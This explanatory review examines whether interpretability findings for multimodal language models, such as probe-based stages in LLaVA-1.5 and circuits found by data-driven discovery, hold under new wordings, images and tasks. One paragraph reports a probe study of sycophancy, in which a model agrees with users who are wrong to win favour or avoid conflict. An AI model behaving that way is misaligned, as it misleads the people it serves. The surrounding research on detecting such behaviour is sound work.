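# Do interpretability findings from controlled prompts and images hold for realistic multimodal reasoning?

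## What does a layer-wise study of a multimodal model measure?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model arrives at its answer by examining the numbers it computes along the way. The language model processes its input in successive steps called layers, numbered from input to output. Much of the interpretability work on multimodal models produces layer-wise findings, which are claims that certain layers do a certain job, such as combining image and text.

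Researchers often reach these findings by asking a few fixed questions about a narrow set of pictures. In open-ended use, the question and the form and length of the answer aren't fixed in advance. A finding transfers if it also holds for inputs, tasks or models other than the ones researchers used to make it. Most of the methods come from work on text-only language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the interpretability of multimodal models as comparatively underexplored.

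### From a photograph to the first word of an answer

Most current multimodal models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, as described in *LRCP* (2026), a paper on trimming the image input. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model of this kind that is often used in interpretability work. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a red bus and asks what colour the bus is.

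The vision encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses for words (*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes). The resulting 576 vectors are the image tokens. The model splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. The image tokens go first in the sequence, followed by the question and then a short marker that opens the assistant's turn.

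This sequence passes through the layers of the language model, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A layer therefore adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. Nearly every layer-wise study uses the vectors $h_i^{\ell}$ as its basic data.

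Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that, because the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions cannot depend on what the user asks. If a researcher rewords the question and changes nothing before it, those vectors stay exactly the same, and any difference must arise at the question tokens or after them.

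After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, the first word of the answer here is "Red". The model then appends that word to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one. When the answer is one word, the model has almost nothing left to generate after this first step, which is why so many studies measure at the last token of the prompt.

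Not every model fits this description. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most models still use a separately pretrained vision encoder, but some recent ones train the encoder from scratch together with the language model, and others drop it and feed the patches almost directly into the language model. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) keeps the three parts but connects them differently. Its projector compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single image token, and features from intermediate levels of the encoder join the image tokens at the first three layers of the language model. Because image information enters such a language model at several points, a claim about the layer where it enters has to specify which point it means.

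### What each measurement can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a dog's breed, from a layer's internal vectors. They run the model on many labelled pictures, store one layer's vector for each picture, and fit weights that turn the vector into a score for each class. The probe picks the class with the highest score. The model's own weights don't change during this training. Repeating the process at every layer shows how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained such probes on dog breeds with a single question, the anchor prompt, and then compared the results for reworded questions with those for the anchor.

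High probe accuracy shows that the property can be read out of the vector, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of work on text models, notes. A probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples, so in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second probe on shuffled labels and checked whether the original was more accurate. They averaged the vectors of all input tokens, whereas Yu and Lee used only the last token's vector, so accuracy figures for "layer 16" in two studies can describe different vectors.

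The logit lens needs no training. Researchers take a vector from an intermediate layer and apply the unembedding matrix to it, as though it had come from the last layer. This ranks the words in the vocabulary by how closely they match the vector. At the last token, the lens shows how the leading candidate for the answer changes from layer to layer. At an image token, it may turn up "bus" where the patch shows part of a bus. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that the ranking at an image token does not show whether the meaning was already there when the token left the projector or whether the language model added it.

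Attention weights record where a token reads from. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and in each head the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

where the head computes $q_i$ from the reading token and $k_j$ from the token that it reads, and $d$ is the length of these two vectors. The softmax makes the weights of each reading token add up to one. The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero where reading is possible and minus infinity where it is not, which forces the weight to zero. A researcher can see, for example, that the word "bus" in the question puts much of its weight on the patches with the bus. That is a fact about the source of the information and not about its effect, since later layers may ignore what the head collected. Lin and colleagues accordingly warn against equating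 attention with explanation.

All three methods observe the model without changing it, so they don't establish whether the model uses the information it encodes. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "green" when the traffic light in the picture is red. Either the model never encoded the red in its internal vectors, or it did but failed to use it, and the wrong answer is the same in both cases. A probe can help distinguish them, but researchers have to change something inside the model to learn whether an answer depends on a particular piece of information.

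Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to other tokens at chosen layers, by setting the corresponding entries of the attention mask to minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues use it because attention is the only channel through which one position can influence another. If they block the question tokens from attending to the image tokens at some layer and the probability of the correct answer falls, then the answer depended on that connection at that layer. If the probability doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. The information may have crossed at an earlier layer, or it may reach the answer indirectly, through the question tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) separates the direct route from the indirect one by blocking the question tokens, the answer tokens, or both from attending to the image.

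Activation patching replaces internal vectors from one run of a model with those from another to see whether the answer changes. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) use it in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* to study models in which image features enter at several depths. They recolour one object in a photograph from red to blue, give the model the original features at one entry point and the recoloured ones at another, and ask for the object's colour. They also ask about a second object that they left alone, to check that the swap has not pushed every answer towards blue. They record both the answer and the difference between the log-probabilities of "blue" and "red", which shows shifts too small to change the answer.

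*Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of text-only models, describes an older form of the method that corrupts the input and then restores clean vectors at one layer and position at a time. Both forms give causal evidence only about the contrast the researcher built in. For example, a red–blue pair tests the route that colour information takes through the model, but the model may process printed text by a different route.

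Researchers sometimes use many interventions of this kind to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they say carries out a task.

### A controlled experiment and a realistic request

A layer-wise experiment can be restricted to one yes/no question, one category of image and one-word answers to make its measurements easier to interpret. When every picture comes with the same question, a difference between two last-token vectors must come from the pictures. A one-word answer also leaves only one position to measure and one probability to track. Zhang and colleagues use six types of question about everyday photographs, but they too limit answers to one word or phrase, and they analyse only questions that the model answers correctly.

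A user might photograph an electricity bill and type "why is this so much?" The model writes a page of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In it, the model finds the total, compares the consumption with the previous period, identifies one reading as the supplier's estimate, and calculates how much that estimate added.

Records of actual use suggest that vague questions are not unusual. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected questions with photographs from Korean online communities and kept 653, ranging from 6 to 2,030 characters. In one, somebody who had taken a hook off the ceiling asked how to remove "this". For *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) gathered 230,000 conversations between users and multimodal models in 138 languages. Neither collection is a representative sample of all use, because Choi and colleagues removed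 questions that were easy for strong models, and the VisionArena conversations come from a platform where people compare models.

The experiment and the bill differ in five ways.

| Dimension | Controlled experiment | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One question, or one template (a fixed sentence pattern) | Informal, vague, different each time |
| Images | One category, with the subject in plain view | Documents, screenshots, cluttered photographs |
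| Task | Recognise an object or one of its attributes | Find, read, compare, calculate, explain |
| Length of answer | One word | A sentence to several pages |
| Model | One or a few open models, often small | Whichever model the user happens to have |

Each difference also changes what the instruments measure. New wording changes the question tokens, through which image information may have to pass, although it leaves the image tokens unchanged, as explained above. A new kind of image can change how much of the evidence each token holds. If an A4 page fills the height of a 336-pixel image, one patch covers about 12 millimetres of the page, enough for several lines of small print, while a dog in the same frame would spread over dozens of patches. A new task may leave the probe without labels. A classifier can learn to predict a dog's breed, but there is no ready list of classes for the reasons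 a bill is high.

The length of a model's answer affects what a probe at the last token of the prompt measures. Liu and colleagues show a model's responses to a question about the colour of a man's shirt. With no further instruction, its answer begins "The man is wearing"; when told to use a single word or phrase, it answers "Yellow." At the last token of the prompt, the model has to produce the colour in the second case but only "The" in the first, where the colour comes several steps later. A probe at that position would therefore capture different stages of the model's work. A longer answer also has many more possible measuring points. In a 32-layer model, a one-token answer involves 32 vectors at the position that predicts it, and a 600-token answer involves 19,200.

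Layer numbers do not carry over directly from one model to another. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) compares three small models of the Qwen family, two with 28 layers and a newer one with 24. Layer 14 is halfway through the first two but about 58% of the way through the third. Converting layer numbers into fractions of depth is not enough to make the models comparable, because only six layers in the newest model use full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation and does not compute a separate weight for each pair of tokens, so attention knockout as described here has no simple counterpart in them.

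A finding may hold along one of these dimensions and fail along another, so transfer has to be tested separately for each. If a researcher goes straight from the dog photographs to the electricity bill and the pattern vanishes, they cannot tell whether the wording, the document, the arithmetic or the page of reasoning made the difference. Changing one thing at a time can be difficult, though. Choi and colleagues paired every question in their collection with an explicit rewrite that kept the same photograph and intent. But the rewrite of the question about the hook names the ceiling and the metal fitting, which the original left to the photograph, so the model also has less to find in the image.

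## What does a small controlled study establish?

Yu and Lee draw a broad conclusion from a small set of materials: photographs of dogs, one question and a few edited versions of it. They infer which layers of a multimodal model process the image, which combine it with the words, which determine the answer and which prepare the answer for output. The design is simple enough that a reader can follow it from the measurements to the conclusion.

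### Dog photographs and a single question

The photographs and their breed labels come from ImageNet, a large image dataset. Yu and Lee use "Does this image show an animal?" as the anchor prompt. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5, they train a probe to predict the breed from the last token's vector.

Yu and Lee then keep the probes fixed and edit the question in three ways. Lexical variants change the wording but keep the meaning, for example by replacing one verb. In negation variants, the question is about something other than an animal, so the expected answer becomes "no". In format variants, the model is instructed to answer 1 or 0 instead of yes or no, which changes the output but not the judgement behind it. For each variant, they run the model again, apply the old probes to the new vectors and compare the accuracy at each layer with the accuracy for the anchor prompt. They exclude every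 image on which the model did not give the expected answer.

Although the question is about animals in general, Yu and Lee chose fine categories such as breed because they make the probe more sensitive to changes in the vector. A probe that only had to tell dogs from cars might succeed even if the vector had changed a good deal. Breeds can differ in small details, so a modest change is more likely to reduce accuracy. Using a single prompt keeps the probe from relying on text cues, since only the pictures differ. Removing the failures presumably serves a similar purpose, since a run in which the model misunderstood the question is a poor guide to how it handles a question it understands.

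### From accuracy curves to four stages

Yu and Lee divide the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 as follows.

| Layers | Accuracy of the old probes | Job that Yu and Lee assign |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Rises, for the rewordings as well as the anchor | Visual grounding: taking in the content of the image |
| 5–11 | Falls sharply for lexical variants | Lexical integration: combining the image with the words |
| 12–15 | Peaks for the 1/0 format | Semantic reasoning: deciding on the answer |
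| 16 and later | Falls for the 1/0 format, recovers for lexical variants, stays low for negation variants | Answer decoding: turning the decision into an output token |

Yu and Lee infer what a layer does from which prompt changes disrupt a probe. If a new verb has no effect in layers 1–4 but disrupts the probe a few layers later, they infer that the words have not yet mixed with the image in the early layers and have begun to in the later ones. If switching the answers from yes/no to 1/0 has little effect, they take the vector to hold the decision in a form that doesn't depend on the symbol for it. In the last layers, the symbol affects the probe and the verb no longer does, as one would expect of layers that prepare a particular token.

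Replacing a single verb lowers accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%, which does not fit neatly with the paper's stages. The paper gives the second stage as layers 5–11 in one place and 5–13 in another. Under the shorter range, a large effect of wording alone occurs in the reasoning stage, while under the longer range, layers 12 and 13 belong to two stages at once. The discrepancy is harmless if the stages are a rough description of depth, but it would matter to anyone choosing one layer to intervene on.

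Yu and Lee repeated the analysis on two other models. One of them, LLaVA-Next-LLaMA-3, divides the image more finely than LLaVA-1.5 and so has about four times as many image tokens. Its training also used a larger and more varied set of example tasks, and its language model has a similar architecture but learned from different text. Its curves closely follow those of LLaVA-1.5, with a peak for the 1/0 format at layers 10–15. Since the pattern stayed the same when all of these features changed together, none of them seems to matter much, unless their effects happened to cancel out.

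In the 28-layer Qwen2-VL, the old probes are accurate on lexical variants in the first layer, but their accuracy then falls sharply and stays low through layer 10. Accuracy on the 1/0 format rises gradually from layer 10 to layer 20. In layers 21–28, accuracy recovers for the lexical variants but not for the negation variants. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's architecture shifts the stages without changing their order. However, their comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because Qwen2-VL also has its own tokenizer and training text. Studies that use other tasks and methods place the stages in still other layers.

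### Other reasons for a probe to fail

The stages depend on how one interprets the failure of a probe that Yu and Lee trained with one wording and used with another. Suppose a layer's vector had only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that with the anchor prompt every picture of a beagle gave $(1, 0)$ and every picture of a poodle gave $(-1, 0)$. A probe that computes $x + y$ and answers "beagle" if the score is above zero would give beagles a score of 1 and poodles a score of −1, so it would get every picture right.

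Suppose a rewording adds $(0, 3)$ to every vector. Beagles move to $(1, 3)$ and poodles to $(-1, 3)$, and the scores become 4 and 2. Both are above zero, so the probe classifies every dog as a beagle, and with equal numbers of the two breeds its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The breeds are still as far apart as before. A new probe trained on the reworded question could separate them perfectly using $x$ alone, and the old probe would also work if its cut-off were moved from 0 to 3.

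The old probe gives weight to $y$ because $y$ was always zero with the anchor prompt, so $x$, $x + y$ and $x - 5y$ all fitted the training data equally well. Using a single prompt keeps text cues out of the experiment, but it also means that changing the text later can change the probe's output. In an example this simple, a penalty on large weights during training would make the probe ignore $y$. But the last-token vector in LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 numbers, and few directions in that space are likely to stay exactly constant across photographs, so a trained probe may well give weight to directions that a new verb shifts.

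With many breeds the same thing happens through the scores of the separate classes. Let $h$ be the vector under the anchor prompt, $\delta$ the shift that the rewording adds, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ the weights and the constant that the probe learned for breed $c$. The new score of that breed is

$$w_c \cdot (h + \delta) + b_c = (w_c \cdot h + b_c) + w_c \cdot \delta$$

The last term is the same for every photograph but differs between breeds. It raises the scores of some breeds and lowers those of others regardless of what the photograph shows. If it is large enough, the probe predicts the same few breeds for every photograph.

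Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a shift of this kind in a text-only model, Gemma-2-9B. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong, and trained a probe to distinguish three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win favour, or to avoid conflict. In the training prompts, an instruction gave the model a matching persona. They then tested the probe on 60 scenarios without this instruction, in which only the situation put pressure on the model. At layer 22 the probe was right in 45% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. When they rescaled each set of vectors using its own mean and spread, which removes a constant shift, the same probe reached 81.7%. A new probe trained on these scenarios scored between 96.7% and 100% across the six layers they tested.

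The new probe may have scored high by recognising situations rather than modes, because each mode came with its own sort of situation, such as a vulnerable friend, a chance of promotion or an angry counterpart. The gain from rescaling is stronger evidence, because rescaling left the old probe's training data and classes unchanged, though the test had only 60 scenarios and the gain was 22 more correct answers.

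Removing a constant shift doesn't always help. If the rewording had put the beagles at $(1, -1)$ and the poodles at $(-1, 1)$, the old probe would have scored both at zero, and no cut-off could have told them apart. The breeds would still be perfectly separable, but along a different direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the general rule for a simple linear network. A probe trained to tell squares from circles among red objects works on blue objects to the extent that the direction from circle to square is the same in both colours. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe is useless on blue objects, and if they are opposite, it is systematically wrong.

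The breed may also have actually become harder to find in the vector. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes the general difficulty of interpreting drops in probe scores, using models trained on a numerical prediction task. When the inputs changed, probe scores fell from 0.64 to 0.40 for one quantity and from 0.64 to 0.34 for another. The raw scores could not show whether the model's internal vectors had become worse or the new inputs carried less information about those quantities. Yu and Lee's design mostly removes the second possibility, because the photographs stay the same. But the last token could still collect less detail about the dog under one wording than under another, and an old probe's accuracy would then look much the same as after a shift.

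Fresh probes can help tell these cases apart, and when researchers have trained them, they have often found much of the information that seemed lost. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied a multimodal model that controls a robot arm from images and a written instruction. They trained probes to read the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling, then changed the scenes, for instance the lighting, the camera angle or the wording of the instruction. They compared old probes on familiar scenes, old probes on changed scenes, and new probes trained and tested on changed scenes. The old probes on changed scenes were the least accurate of the three in 96.6% of the comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. New probes recovered only part of the lost accuracy for the gripper, so some information about its position had probably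 been lost. The experiment mixes several kinds of change in a model that had gone through further rounds of training, so it can't show how much effect changing a single verb would have.

Results from text-only models are similar. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the better probes for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 when trained and tested on data from the same source, and 0.26 when trained on a single other dataset for the same task. Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the model's internal vectors did contain information about reliability, but they encoded it differently from one dataset to another.

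This matters for the stage that Yu and Lee call lexical integration. In the toy example, the rewording adds the same $(0, 3)$ to a beagle and to a poodle, so the words have reached the last token but have not combined with the picture. If a layer integrates words and image, the effect of a rewording should depend on the picture. An old probe's average accuracy does not show whether it does.

The evidence for the first stage has a similar gap. Steady probe accuracy in layers 1–4 means that the new wording doesn't change the directions the probe uses, but it may still change others. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) suggests that this is plausible, again from text-only models. Across 14 models and 19 opening instructions of five types, a classifier identified the type of instruction from the model's internal vectors with at least 85% accuracy at every layer and 97.8% on average, against a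 chance level of 21%. The overall arrangement of the vectors changed only at certain layers. If LLaVA-1.5 behaves the same way, the text of the question affects the vector at the last token well before layer 5.

### A probe for something the question does not need

A model's internal vectors may encode a dog's breed even when the model only has to say whether a photograph shows an animal. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested for this kind of unneeded information in small text models, using artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled which properties were useful. Probes detected a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Models with less capacity kept less unneeded information, so how much a probe finds depends partly on the model's capacity.

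Yu and Lee use the breed as an indicator, with a loss of accuracy signalling that the vector has changed, and don't claim that the model uses it. That is a fair choice, but it limits what the third stage can show. Under the anchor prompt the correct answer is "yes" for every photograph, so the decision never varies and a breed probe can't learn to detect it. A probe for the decision itself would need examples of both answers. The peak at layers 12–15 shows that switching from yes/no to 1/0 disturbs the breed information less there than elsewhere. Concluding that these layers make the decision requires assuming that the breed information stays stable because the decision does.

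Even a probe for the right property may mislead researchers about which layers affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests vision transformers, which process an image as patches, on counting objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors for the patches that showed the objects, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

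Probe results and intervention effects can also differ in multimodal language models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applied a probe to the last input token of Chameleon-7B, which processes image and text tokens together from the first layer. The probe reached its ceiling at every layer, but an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, the probe succeeded only in certain layers, and an intervention along the tested direction had no effect.

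Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) report the case closest to Yu and Lee's in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited ostrich with three, and asked how many legs the animal had. Like Yu and Lee, they trained a probe for each layer on the last token of the prompt, but they used small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the familiar number, at least one intermediate-layer probe that was also reliable on other pictures gave the correct count a probability above one half.

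Zhou and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether those intermediate vectors affected the answer. They copied the last-token vector from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time. Patching had little effect on the answer through the middle layers. The effect began around layers 21–23, and its average size more than tripled at layer 27. A study that used only probes could easily have placed the step that determines the answer many layers too early.

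### A few edits and only the successes

A drop after one change of verb might be caused by rewording in general or by that particular verb. Yu and Lee tried only a handful of edits, and adding photographs would not help, since a thousand photographs of dogs with the same new verb still test only one new verb. Suppose that five rewordings, drawn at random from everything users might type, all produced the drop. The share of all rewordings that produce it could still be as low as 55%, the value at which five out of five would do so one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Yu and Lee also did not draw their edits at random, because they deliberately kept them small to hold everything else the same.

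Filtering changes which pictures the result describes. Let $p$ be the share of pictures that pass the filter, $D_{\text{kept}}$ the average drop in accuracy for those pictures and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average drop for the rest. The drop over all pictures is $D_{\text{all}} = p\,D_{\text{kept}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{removed}}$, so the filter introduces an error of

$$D_{\text{kept}} - D_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(D_{\text{kept}} - D_{\text{removed}})$$

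If a rewording lowers the score by 40 percentage points on the kept pictures and by 10 on the others, the error is 0.6 points when 98% of the pictures pass and 12 points when 60% do. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows the same dependence on the pass rate in text-only tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. On arithmetic problems of intermediate difficulty, the scores for correct cases and for all cases differed by 7.4 percentage points. On logic problems that the model nearly always solved, the two scores were identical, as the formula predicts.

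Filtering for correct answers probably removes few photographs when the question is as easy as whether a dog is an animal, so this error may be small in Yu and Lee's results. It would grow quickly with harder material. In the experiment with altered animals, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the 197 edited ones. Filtering for correct answers there would have removed 191 edited pictures, including every case where the model had the right count internally but gave the wrong answer.

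An explanation of how a model gets answers right can fail to explain its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this with circuits in GPT-2 small, a text-only model, on a task that involved completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. In one standard test, four circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding some omitted components back to one hand-built circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no change on correct answers. Those components therefore mattered mainly when the model made mistakes.

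The expected answer also doesn't prove that the model looked closely at the image. Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred pictures until the outlines of objects were indiscernible. On RePOPE, a test made up of questions about whether a given object is present, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of these were correct. The anchor prompt is the same type of question, and the right answer is always "yes". The negation variants offer some protection, because a model that always said "yes" would fail them, but a photograph can still pass the filter for the anchor prompt because the model habitually answers "yes".

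### What Yu and Lee's results support

The drop at layer 13 is a finding about probes that does not depend on a theory of stages. Changing one verb in the question can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy, even when the pictures and the question's meaning stay the same. Anyone using a probe to monitor a model in open-ended use has to account for this, whether the cause is a shift, a change of direction or a real loss of information.

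The results for the late layers are the best evidence for a stage. Lexical and negation variants both change words in the question. If any change of words were enough to break a probe, its accuracy should stay low for both, but it recovers only for the lexical variants. By that point, the vector at the last token therefore seems to depend more on the answer than on the exact wording. A constant shift for each answer, one for "yes" and another for "no", could still explain this, but then the shift itself would encode the answer. Something like this has to happen in any model that produces its answer from the last vector, so Yu and Lee's contribution is an estimate of how deep in the model it begins.

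Three models showed a similar order, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to LLaVA-1.5. The wording disturbs the probes most in the earlier and middle layers, and the expected answer matters near the end. The method also takes little compute to identify layers for closer study, since it needs only stored vectors and simple classifiers. The curves alone don't justify the names given to the stages. Supporting those names would require further tests, such as retraining the probes for each wording or intervening on the layers.

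In their limitations section, Yu and Lee say that the stages might blur or move in other architectures, such as those that merge image and text before the language model or from its first layer. They do not mention other prompts or other kinds of image. Applying the stages to a photographed electricity bill and the question "why is this so much?" changes both the prompt and the kind of image, even if the model is still LLaVA-1.5.

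## Do the findings hold when the wording changes?

Wording is the easiest difference between an experiment and a realistic request to test on its own, because researchers can rewrite the question without changing the picture or the model. The most thorough tests of rewording use text-only language models, so their results are relevant to a multimodal model only through the language model inside it. These tests mostly examine circuits, whereas Yu and Lee examined layers and found that one new verb could sharply lower a probe's accuracy.

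### How faithful is a circuit?

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and its edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. They estimate how much each edge affects the answer to each prompt, average these scores over a dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages. They then ablate, or disable, everything else and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure this with a faithfulness score:

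$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Ablating a component means replacing its activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, which resembles the original but lacks the clue to the answer. The function $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer as that answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities.

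For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If "Mary" scores 5 points higher than "John" in the full model, 1 point higher in the fully ablated model, and 4.2 points higher in the circuit, then $f = (4.2 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.8$.

A circuit with a score of 1 matches the full model, and one with a score of 0 does no better than the fully ablated model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can also be negative. It becomes unstable when the full and ablated models behave almost identically, because the denominator is then close to zero. For one set of prompts, the score could swing by roughly 122 percentage points between random resamples of the test prompts, so Rai and colleagues excluded the comparison.

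### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task still works on another. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of word involved. Indirect object identification, which is completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, had 7 variants. Entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them, had 17. Addition had 5, and continuing a repeated sequence had 3.

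They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the resulting circuit on 200 held-out prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

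Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. A one-way result may mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that two distinct mechanisms share some parts.

The paper's most striking example is entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which box the last sentence is about. Rai and colleagues report that the faithfulness of the first box's circuit falls from 0.93 to 0.27 when the last sentence is about the eighth box. However, their appendix gives that circuit a score of 0.80 on first-box prompts and lists 0.93 as the score of the eighth box's circuit on eighth-box prompts. With either starting score, the first box's circuit fails badly on the eighth box, though it still scores 0.68 on the seventh.

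Only about 15 of the 136 pairs change the phrasing, word order or punctuation. In 98 pairs, the variants differ in the length of the entity-binding list or in the position of the item the prompt asks about. None of the seven pairs that failed in both directions is a paraphrase. Three replace first names with labels such as "Person X", three involve the eighth box, and one compares a sentence about three people with a two-person story that has an extra sentence. The figure of 43 out of 136 therefore does not estimate how often circuits survive paraphrasing.

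The closest thing to a paraphrase test used three wordings to have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add two numbers. The circuit found with "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" and similar questions scored 0.97 on that wording, 0.98 on questions worded with "sum", and 1.01 on questions like "How much is 20 plus 40?"

The order of the names mattered more in GPT-2 small than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that begin "When Mary and John" scored 0.52 on prompts that begin "When John and Mary", compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on the latter prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 0.86 and 0.90.

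Even circuits that fail to transfer share many edges. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so most of the mismatch appears even when the variant stays the same.

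### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Researchers could respond by using a dataset with many wordings to find the circuit. This may raise the score without showing whether the model handles all the wordings in the same way. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by finding a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a mixture of two tasks, half addition and half entity binding.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
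|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's prompts, so the two tasks appear to depend on different mechanisms. Yet the mixed circuit works on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% are in both of those circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

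This happens because edge scores are averaged across prompts. An edge that scores 10 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt averages 5 in an even mixture, so it ranks above an edge that scores 1 on both. The top 5% of edges can therefore include the important ones for both mechanisms, and the entity-binding edges do little harm when researchers test the circuit on addition. A reader who saw only the mixed circuit and its high test scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

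An average score can also hide a mechanism that the circuit has missed. Suppose 90% of the test prompts follow one template, and the circuit scores 0.95 on those and 0.20 on the rest. If the formula's denominator is the same for both groups, the overall score is 0.875, which looks like a success.

Layer-wise curves can have the same problem. If a model combined image and text at layer 8 for half the wordings and at layer 16 for the rest, the average curve would suggest that it combined them in two steps, even though it used only one step for each wording.

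Mixing does not always produce a combined circuit. With a cruder method of scoring edges, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had in effect captured only addition. Rai and colleagues therefore say that the usual procedure allows hidden mixtures, not that they occur in every mixed dataset.

To address this, they group the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they record which edges account for 99% of the total edge score, compress this record to 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts. They then find a separate circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task.

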